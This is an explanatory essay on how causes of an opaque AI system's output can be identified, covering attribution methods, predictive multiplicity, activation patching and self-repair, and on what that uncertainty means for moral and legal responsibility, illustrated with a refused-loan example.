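# Uncertainty about what caused an opaque AI system's output, and what it means for responsibility

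## What can cause an AI system's output, and what it means to be responsible for it

An AI system is opaque if people cannot fully trace how it turns an input into an output, even when they have its code and parameters. Most systems built by machine learning are opaque in this sense, including the scoring models that lenders use and the large language models behind chatbots. When such a system produces a harmful or puzzling output, an engineer may need to know the cause to fix a fault, and a court may need to know it to decide who should pay. Often the best explanation anyone can give them is incomplete.

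These systems are opaque because nobody writes down the rules they follow. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule ("refuse if income is below 20,000") and can read it later. In machine learning, the developer chooses a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training program adjusts them until the outputs match a large set of examples closely enough. Someone with every parameter could in principle repeat the arithmetic for a given input, but several billion multiplications would not show which facts about the input mattered.

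### Kinds of opacity

The usual definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that ordinary opacity is accidental, because a scientist baffled by an instrument can study it or trust a colleague who understands it. When opacity is essential, studying the process cannot remove it, and there is no colleague who understands the process. Humphreys thought most simulations were already essentially opaque, because their computations were too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in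 practice.

Humphreys's definition depends on what counts as a "relevant element", and *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) argues that this creates a dilemma. If the elements of a climate simulation are large steps, such as the state of the model at each date, a scientist can inspect them, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to inspect, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits AI better. Someone investigating a refused loan has little use for the individual multiplications. She needs to know whether one bad entry was enough to cause the refusal, and she may be able to find that out while most of the computation stays obscure.

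Opacity also has different sources, which call for different remedies. In a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell separated deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the systems themselves. Disclosure removes secrecy, and education or a hired expert makes up for missing skill, but neither does much about complexity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who does not know the reasons for an output. He calls it shallow when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided" but could find out the reasons if it wanted to, and deep when even an expert making every effort could not remove it. A single refusal can involve several kinds of opacity if the bank keeps its model secret, the customer could not understand it anyway, and the bank's own analysts cannot trace the result.

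### Where a cause can lie

Roughly, a causal factor is anything that would have changed the output, or its probability, if it had been different. Such factors can lie in the input, the internal computation, training or deployment.

The input is whatever enters the system in a given case, such as an application form, a photograph or a typed question. It's the easiest place to experiment, but finding a cause there can still leave most of the explanation missing. Koskinen recounts an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small printable patch that made image classifiers output "toaster", whatever else was in the picture. The patch caused the label, as anyone can check by removing it, but why it worked was not entirely clear. That question concerns the internal computation, which is the intermediate numbers the system calculates between input and output.

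Training explains why the parameters have the values they do. The most obvious influence is the training examples. Müller observes that if police data on suspects carry a bias about skin colour, a program that learns from those data will reproduce it. Chance also affects the values, because training programs commonly start from random parameter values and shuffle the examples. Two models trained on identical data can therefore disagree about the same person. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects this kind of arbitrariness with the legal sense of the word, in which an arbitrary decision may violate due process.

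Deployment covers how an organisation runs the finished model. For a language model, that includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see), the tools the model can call, the settings, the hardware, and any human operator who edits or approves the output. It also includes deliberate randomness. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's Claude models calculate a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. As a result, two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers even when nothing has gone wrong.

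Changes to how an AI model is deployed can worsen its output even when the model itself stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. A bug had kept deleting the record of earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt had capped the length of replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights, or parameters, had not changed. To find the effect of the system prompt, engineers removed lines from it and reran a broad set of tests; one test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. Weeks of testing before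 release had shown no such drop. This is the company's own account of its faults. The engineers' method was to make an intervention, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed to see how the output changes.

An output can have causes in several of these places at once. Training fixed the parameters, the parameters shaped the computation, and the computation ran on a particular input under particular settings. The answer to "Was it the data or the prompt?" is often "both", because changing either would have changed the output.

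### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant whose file contains two false entries: a missed payment recorded by a credit bureau and a low income reported by a payroll-data firm. The model always gives the same answer for the same file, and it follows one of two rules. Under Rule A, either entry is enough for a refusal, but under Rule B it takes both.

| Missed payment on file | Low income on file | Rule A | Rule B |
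|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Approve |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Approve |
| No | No | Approve | Approve |

The applicant has only the top row, which fits both rules, so the refusal alone doesn't reveal which rule the model used. Correcting one entry and rerunning the model will, because Rule A would still produce a refusal and Rule B would produce an approval.

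"Why was she refused?" can mean at least three things. The first is what would have changed the outcome. Correcting either entry would have been enough under Rule B, but Rule A would have required correcting both. The second is what caused this particular refusal, given this file and this run. The third is what makes the system behave this way in general, and the answer to that is the rule itself, along with whatever in training produced it. These answers can differ. For example, missed payments might raise the refusal rate across all applicants but have played no part in the refusal of someone whose file contains none.

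Müller points out that people who ask why they were refused a credit card usually want a justification as well as a causal explanation. In the loan case, a perfect causal account would trace the refusal to two false entries, which would show that there was no good reason for it.

The familiar way to decide what caused the output on this occasion is the but-for test, on which a factor is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Both entries pass this test under Rule B, but both fail under Rule A, because if either is removed, the other still brings about the refusal. Taken at face value, the test implies that neither entry caused the refusal under Rule A, which is hard to believe. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different test, known as NESS, on which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. This means that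 a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions, all of them actually present, that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor. Under Rule A, the missed payment and the rule form one such set, and the low income and the rule form another. Under Rule B, the set has to contain both entries, and each is necessary to it. NESS therefore counts both entries as causes under either rule.

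That disagreement between tests is one of three reasons for being unsure about a cause. Sometimes evidence is missing, for example because the lender has since overwritten the file or replaced the model. Sometimes the evidence is all there but fits several answers, as the single refusal fits both Rule A and Rule B. Sometimes the question is not yet precise enough to have one answer. Two people who know the file, the rule and every row of the table can still disagree about whether the missed payment caused a Rule A refusal, because one is using the but-for test and the other is using NESS. Better record-keeping helps with missing evidence and experiments help with rival explanations, but neither will settle a dispute over what "caused" means. For that, people have to choose a meaning that suits the purpose of the question.

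### Why real systems are harder

The loan case is easy because someone has already narrowed the possibilities to two rules. If the model might instead follow a third rule and look only at missed payments, one rerun may not be enough, because an approval after correcting the missed payment would fit both that rule and Rule B. When a file has only two yes-or-no entries, four runs cover every possible file and settle the question, but with twenty entries there are just over a million possible files.

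Nobody tests every combination of inputs, so investigators look for shortcuts, and the obvious one is to change a single input at a time. This fails under Rule A, because the refusal stands when either the missed payment or the income is corrected alone. An investigator who stopped there would report that neither entry made any difference. Testing pairs would catch this, but a thousand inputs contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and interactions may involve more than three inputs. Attribution methods are meant to condense all of this into one list that gives each input a number for its share in the output.

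Inputs are also hard to vary separately. Removing a word from a sentence may leave nonsense, and the new output then reflects the nonsense as well as the missing word. If the output is partly random, a single rerun proves little, because the investigator is comparing probabilities. Distinguishing a 70% refusal rate from a 60% one takes roughly 350 runs of each version of the input by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

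### Who can see what

Experiments also require access, which varies widely among the parties involved. The decision subject, here the applicant, sees the refusal and perhaps a short list of reasons. She may never have heard of the payroll-data firm. The user, here a loan officer, sees the file and the output but probably not the settings. The deployer, here the lender, holds the records and can rerun the model, but may know little about its training if it bought the model from a software company. The developer has the parameters and the training data but may not have seen the applicant's file.

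Anthropic had trouble getting the evidence it needed to diagnose faults even in models it had developed and deployed itself. It reports that during three overlapping faults in August and September 2025, privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which kept them from the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, so some users got bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Another fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. It took weeks to connect the problems users saw to their causes in the system.

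### Senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" has even more meanings than "cause". Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four. Being causally responsible means being a cause, though not necessarily the only or most important one. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a credit bureau's duty to keep accurate records. Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In the common-law tort of negligence, it requires that someone owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. Moral responsibility, on their account, requires that a person or institution caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires falling short of a moral duty or standard of care.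 Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can be causally responsible, but not morally or legally responsible.

In this scheme, causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability, so uncertainty about causes makes both uncertain. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers take it to imply blame. In the loan case, both data firms are causally responsible by the NESS test. Whether either deserves blame depends on facts that can't be learned from the model's behaviour, such as how the false entry got there and whether anyone had reason to check it. Under Rule A, each firm can also truthfully say that the applicant would have lost the loan even without that firm's mistake. In some theories of causation, each firm has a degree of responsibility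 between 0 and 1.

Epistemic responsibility means being answerable for the quality of a claim or result, whether or not it harms anyone. If a loan officer writes "poor credit risk" in a file, someone should be able to answer for that claim. Koskinen describes how large scientific teams already publish results that no single member could fully vouch for, by trusting colleagues who can answer for their own parts.

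Finally, accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a regulator or a court. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, to mean deserving blame or resentment.) This duty does not depend on fault. The lender may owe the applicant an account of the refusal even if it was not careless, and even before anyone has established the cause. It could start by explaining which entries it relied on, where they came from, and what happened when it corrected one and reran the model.

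## Working out which inputs mattered

Attribution methods give each part of the input (each *feature*) a number for its share in one output. The best-known are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. All three compare the model's behaviour on the real input with its behaviour on altered versions, but they differ in which alterations they use and how they average the results.

### How the methods assign shares

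LIME builds a simple imitation of the model that only has to be accurate for inputs close to one case. As *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes it, the software makes many altered copies of the file, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then finds the weighted sum of features that best matches the model's outputs. Each feature's coefficient in that sum is its attribution. The imitation can be rough. When Patel applied LIME to a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars, the fitted sum for a typical person accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's outputs.

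SHAP adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. The features take the place of the players. An analyst first chooses a baseline, which is a file (or a set of files) to compare with the real one. The software starts from the baseline, switches the features one at a time to their real values, and records how much the output changes at each step. The effect of a switch can depend on which switches came before it, so the method averages over every possible order. The share of feature *j* among *d* features is

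$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is a group of features that already have their real values, and *v(S)* is the model's output at that stage, averaged over the baseline files if there are several. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. Twelve features form 4,096 groups, so a common version called KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a random sample of groups.

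Integrated gradients suits models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. The software moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline *b* to the real input *x*. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how steeply the output would rise or fall if feature *j* alone changed slightly. It averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the distance that feature *j* has moved:

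$$\phi_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

### The loan file under both rules

In the loan case, either the false missed payment or the false low income is enough for a refusal under Rule A, while Rule B takes both. Count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and let the baseline be a file in which both entries are correct. There are two orders in which to put the false entries back:

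| Order of the false entries | Effect of the missed payment, Rule A | Effect of the missed payment, Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 1 | 0 |
| Low income first | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The missed payment and the low income each get one half under both rules, because each rule treats the two entries alike. But correcting only one entry reverses the refusal only under Rule B, so an applicant can't tell from these numbers whether it's worth getting just the credit bureau's mistake fixed.

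Integrated gradients also gives each entry one half under both rules. A yes-or-no rule has no slopes, so suppose that each entry can take any value from 0 (correct) to 1 (false), and write *m* for the missed payment and *i* for the income. The score *m + i − mi* matches Rule A on all four possible files, and *mi* matches Rule B. Along the line from the clean file to the applicant's file, the slope for the missed payment falls steadily from 1 to 0 under Rule A and rises steadily from 0 to 1 under Rule B, so both slopes average one half. At the applicant's own file, the slope is 0 under Rule A and 1 under Rule B, so in this case the cruder measurement, which skips the averaging, distinguishes the rules.

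LIME's result depends on how much less weight it gives to files that differ from hers. If all four files count equally, every share is again one half. If each changed entry divides a file's weight by four, each entry gets 0.2 under Rule A and 0.8 under Rule B. Only the files that differ from hers by one entry show what a single correction would do, and equal weighting gives the file with both entries changed just as much weight.

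### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem in the loan case extends well beyond its two small rules. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the difference between the output for the real file and the average output for the baseline. In the loan case, the two halves add up to the 1 that separates refusal from approval. A method is *linear* if each feature's share depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.

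The theorem is about counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the model would output if one feature moved slightly from its real value while the others stayed the same. For example, someone who sees only the attribution might have to decide whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Flipping a coin would be right half the time whichever answer was true, while always answering "raise" would be right every time that was true and never otherwise. With either strategy, the success rates for the two possibilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a complete and linear method, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

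The proof needs three conditions. The features must take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few distinct ones. The baseline must include some value outside the small range under study, and a single training example is enough. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions made of joined straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The loan rules illustrate the theorem, but it doesn't cover them because their entries take only two values.

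Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the family has both. That model follows the given behaviour near her file, and its outputs further away, where the baseline lies, vary in whatever way produces the given attribution. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a change in her income even though the attribution method assigns income the same share in both.

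So a positive share doesn't show that raising a feature would raise the output, and a share of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of who may join cancer drug trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion needs evidence beyond the Shapley values.

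The theorem limits what people can conclude from an attribution method that satisfies its two requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) incorrectly summarises it as showing that no method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements.

The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the family, including contorted ones that training might never produce, so attribution could work much better on a particular lender's model. It doesn't apply to purely linear models, whose behaviour all the usual methods recover exactly. It also limits only what an analyst can conclude from the attribution alone, and an analyst may have other evidence about the model.

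To see whether the worst case was typical, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. The networks were small and the tests did not include the tree-based models discussed below, but the results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

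### Why methods disagree

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues gave the "disagreement problem" its name. They found that attribution methods often ranked features differently for the same prediction, and that practitioners chose between them by rules of thumb. By Sarpong and Commey's account, the study compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

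Later work has explained much of this disagreement. One cause is the choice of baseline. Suppose the lender's typical customer has a low income but no missed payments, and an analyst uses that customer's file as the baseline. Under Rule A the model refuses the typical customer too, so there is no difference to divide and both entries get zero. Under Rule B the missed payment gets 1 and the low income gets zero. These numbers are as correct as the earlier halves, but they compare the applicant with this customer, whereas the halves compared her with someone with a clean file.

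Interactions between features are another cause. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of handling them. The *pure* effect of a feature is the change from adding it alone to the baseline, and the *full* effect is the change from removing it when all the other features are present. Shapley values lie in between and divide the interaction among the features involved. In the loan case, with the clean baseline, the missed payment has a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of 0 under Rule A, and these values are reversed under Rule B. The Shapley value is one half under both rules, so it doesn't distinguish them. A lender that reported the pure and full effects separately would reveal which rule it used.

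When inputs are correlated, it matters how the method replaces a feature it has removed. The *marginal* version of SHAP uses values from other people's files, whatever else the applicant's file contains. The *conditional* version uses values only from people whose remaining entries match hers. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent. Herbinger and colleagues give an example in which the model's output includes the sum *X₃ + 2X₄*, and *X₄* tends to follow *X₃*. The marginal version attributes the term *2X₄* to *X₄*, while the conditional version also attributes to it the value of *X₃* expected from knowing *X₄*.

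The conditional version can give a large share to a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is a good predictor of one that the model uses. This version is therefore a poor guide to what caused the model's output, though it may be a good guide to what information the data contain. The marginal version avoids this mistake but runs the model on files that could hardly exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. As Patel notes, earlier work showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this by making a biased model produce unbiased-looking outputs on such files.

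*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a weighted sum of others, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It proposes averaging the attributions of many independently trained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. That should give a more stable ranking, but the average describes a group of models rather than the one that refused the applicant.

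LIME and KernelSHAP also rely on random sampling, so their numbers change a little each time. Patel explained predictions for the same 120 people several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. On a common scale, the share LIME assigned to age varied about five times as much between runs as the share KernelSHAP assigned. Patel then rounded people's ages into a few bands before passing them to the same model. This changed the model's prediction for at most 5.8% of people and, for a typical person, left the top three features the same. But KernelSHAP's share for age typically moved by between 2.4 and 59 times its normal run-to-run variation, depending on the bands. Some movement was to be expected because the model received slightly different ages, but anyone who tells an applicant that age counted "a little" or "a lot" may be reporting the effect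 of a routine choice about data preparation.

Methods for working out which inputs mattered can agree only partly. In a credit-risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A lender that must tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal could therefore give a different reason depending on which method it used. The paper also warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result would be "not the consensus of anything".

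### One prediction, several explanations

The same explanation method can also give different explanations for different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets from fields including credit, medicine and criminal justice. Four were tree-based models, which combine many branching sequences of simple tests on the features. The fifth was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, applied SHAP to each model, and made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of the resulting rankings.

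The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana found that, across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of their top three features and 8% had none in common.

The study's census case shows how this could affect an audit. A tree-based model called XGBoost and a logistic regression made the same income predictions for 200 people, but for 99.5% of them the top three features differed. XGBoost's were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor who used SHAP to look for sex discrimination would flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost, despite their identical predictions.

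Both explanations could be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But passing XGBoost would be rash. The dataset's relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so a model can use a person's sex without using the column labelled "sex". An auditor would do better to change the recorded sex and relationship together and see whether XGBoost's prediction changes.

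Some of the measured disagreement may come from SHAP rather than the models. Thackshanaramana used a version of SHAP made for trees on the tree-based models and KernelSHAP on the logistic regression. Tree-based models agreed more with each other than with the logistic regression, but this gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when LIME replaced SHAP on five of the datasets.

The paper also claims that retraining a model with a new random seed makes no difference, because the explanations of two XGBoost models that differed only in their seed had a correlation of exactly 1.000. This suggests that training involved no randomness for the seed to control, as would happen if the standard settings used no random sampling. The average correlation was only 0.55 for pairs of neural networks, whose training starts from random values.

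### One person, several decisions

Equally accurate models can also disagree about the decision itself, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that as long as a model makes some mistakes, another model can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Multiplicity doesn't show that a developer has been careless, because developers arrive at different models by preparing the data differently, choosing another type of model, or just starting the training from a different random seed.

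In Thackshanaramana's data, the five models all agreed on an average of 68.3% of test cases. In the other 31.7%, at least one model predicted differently, so the choice of model could have changed the prediction. The five include several types of model, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites evidence that seeds matter too. Ganesh and colleagues retrained models and found that randomness in training made measures of fairness between groups vary substantially from run to run.

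Suppose the lender trained its model twice, with different random seeds, and kept one version at random. If the discarded version would have approved the applicant, the seed is a but-for cause of her refusal. No attribution would reveal this, because attributions only divide the kept model's output among its inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether such a refusal is arbitrary. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that it is, because the lender could just as well have chosen the other model. They add that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report how well a system performs for specific persons as well as overall. They also say that a set of models can't make a reliable prediction about someone when the models' individual predictions for her conflict sharply. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to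 describe the position of a lender that refuses a loan when an equally accurate model would have granted it.

The lender applies a single fixed rule to everyone, so two applicants with identical files get identical answers. This rules out one kind of arbitrariness, but it doesn't give a refused applicant a reason why the lender should use that rule rather than an equally accurate one under which she would be approved.

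*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) interprets disagreement among good models differently, as a possible sign that a case is fundamentally difficult. On this view, disagreement is useful because it identifies the cases that a person should review. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly recommend that providers calculate how much comparable models disagree about each person and give that information to the organisations that use the system.

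A human reviewer helps only if she doesn't simply follow the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment that tested this in selective college admissions. The researchers showed each reviewer scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, to measure how much the choice of model affected the final decision.

The problem may also be smaller in practice than the theoretical worst case. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied models that estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Models of similar accuracy agreed substantially more often than the worst-case guarantee implied. Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of them produces. In lending, the same policy would mean approving anyone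 whom at least one good model would approve. That would settle the applicant's complaint, but the lender would probably make more bad loans. The policy wouldn't work for a college with a fixed number of places.

### Whether agreement confirms a cause

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients could all rank the missed payment first even if it didn't cause the refusal. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement as "a practical indicator of explanation robustness". This makes sense when the concern is that sampling noise or a peculiarity of one method has distorted its result.

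Comparing attribution methods doesn't help with errors that the methods share. With a clean file as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly about the applicant's loan file, and they give the same answer under two rules that respond differently to a correction. They agree because both average over the steps from the clean file to the applicant's.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested agreement between attribution methods against the effects of interventions. They studied features of the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, rather than words in its input. They trained a small classifier to judge from those features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, then ranked the features using SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. To measure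 real effects, they turned up each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at 0.28 at best. In a second test, with a linear classifier, the three methods reduced to the same formula and so agreed completely, but their correlation with the measured effects was only 0.26.

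This comparison is imperfect because the attributions explained the small classifier, while the interventions acted on GPT-2, and the two may use the features differently. That difference could cause some of the mismatch, so the methods may still explain the classifier. Even so, the results show that near-perfect agreement can coexist with a poor match to the effects of intervening on the system of interest.

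In the same study, the methods had trouble identifying the effects of missing words. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, attributions picked out the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score fell to 0.52. A loan refusal can also depend on missing information, such as a repaid debt that nobody recorded, and an analyst who relies on attributions may overlook it.

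Agreement between methods is better evidence when they differ in the assumption in doubt. Someone worried about interactions should compare pure effects with full effects, and someone worried about the baseline should try several baselines. Agreement between two versions of SHAP with the same baseline can't resolve either concern.

Rerunning the model on a changed file avoids the problem because it directly measures what the model would have done. The lender may also owe the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states which changes would have reversed a refusal. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many reruns are needed when the investigator knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose she wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a feature's value can shift the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula implies that five randomly chosen changes would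 detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features varied together, the number rises to roughly 20,000, and this worst-case figure soon becomes impractical as more features are added.

Attributions can help an investigator decide what to test. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least two of three black marks, and an applicant's file wrongly contains all three. Correcting one mark still leaves two, so the applicant is still refused, and adding one mark to a clean file doesn't cause a refusal. An investigator who made only single changes would therefore find no effect, while SHAP with a clean baseline would give each mark one third and every other entry zero. She could not test every pair of entries in a long file, but the three marks form only three pairs, and correcting both marks in any pair gets the applicant approved.

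## Working out which internal processes mattered

Rerunning a model on changed inputs shows which inputs mattered, but not how the model used them. Someone with access to the parameters can also experiment inside the model, by changing its intermediate numbers, called *activations*, during a run and checking whether the output changes. In a language model, many activations belong to neurons, which each compute a single number. Others belong to attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Neurons and attention heads are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers before it.

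Just watching which parts of a model are active can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), an informal research note, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features (patterns of internal activity that researchers have matched to concepts) became active, and both seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer, but it did change the model's answer when researchers asked for green's numerical colour code.

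### Removing and replacing activity

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution during a run. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero. Researchers can also replace the activation with its average over other prompts, or resample it, which means using its value from one other prompt. *Activation patching* is more targeted because the replacement values come from a prompt chosen to test a particular idea.

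In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire demonstrated ablation by removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reproduced this kind of effect in three much smaller models by patching groups of 12 neurons.

The question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model presumably has to work out that the main character is Simba and then recall that Scar killed Simba's father. The experiment went as follows:

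1. Run the model on an easier question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and save the activations of 12 neurons at the last word of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the original question, but overwrite those 12 activations with the saved ones.
3. Subtract the model's score for "Simba" from its score for "Scar". This margin is positive when the model prefers "Scar" and negative when it prefers "Simba".

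The patch made the margin negative, so the answer flipped. Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, choosing 12 influential neurons for each. Patching these flipped most of the answers, while patching 12 random neurons flipped none.

When Yavuz patched in activations from a different two-step question, which had nothing to do with Simba, the margin typically still fell by 85% to 92%. Much of the patch's effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer, so the effect doesn't establish that the 12 neurons carry the information "Simba".

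The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. In a separate test, Yavuz gave a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. These neurons had nearly the same activation regardless of the question. The model needed that activity to answer well, but there was no evidence that it carried information about Paris in particular.

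Both results are correct, and a lender could see the same difference. Suppose its model adds 50 points to every applicant's score. Removing those points might turn an approval into a refusal, but the points can't explain why the model refused one applicant and approved another. To explain that, an investigator has to substitute values from other applicants' files.

### When a backup hides a cause

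Ablation can also make a real cause look unimportant, because later parts of the model may compensate for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often took over part of its work. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

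This is self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues give a small formula for it. Let *u* be a signal from the input, *x* the main component and *f* its backup, and let the output be

$$y=x+f(x,u),\qquad f(x,u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a normal run, *x* equals *u* and the backup contributes nothing, so the output is *u*. If a researcher sets *x* to zero, the backup contributes *u* and the output stays the same. The *total effect* of setting *x* to zero is zero, even though *x* produced the whole output in the normal run. To see what *x* contributed, the researcher has to set it to zero while holding the backup at its normal value of zero. The output then falls from *u* to zero, and this drop is the *direct effect*.

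Measuring only direct effects leaves out everything a component does through later ones. In the same study, the early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. An investigator needs both measurements, and a large gap between them is a reason to look for a backup.

Backups are common. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was an early proposed explanation for the backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The repair was imperfect, so removing a component usually still had a small effect. A sensitive enough test may therefore detect a cause that a backup has mostly hidden.

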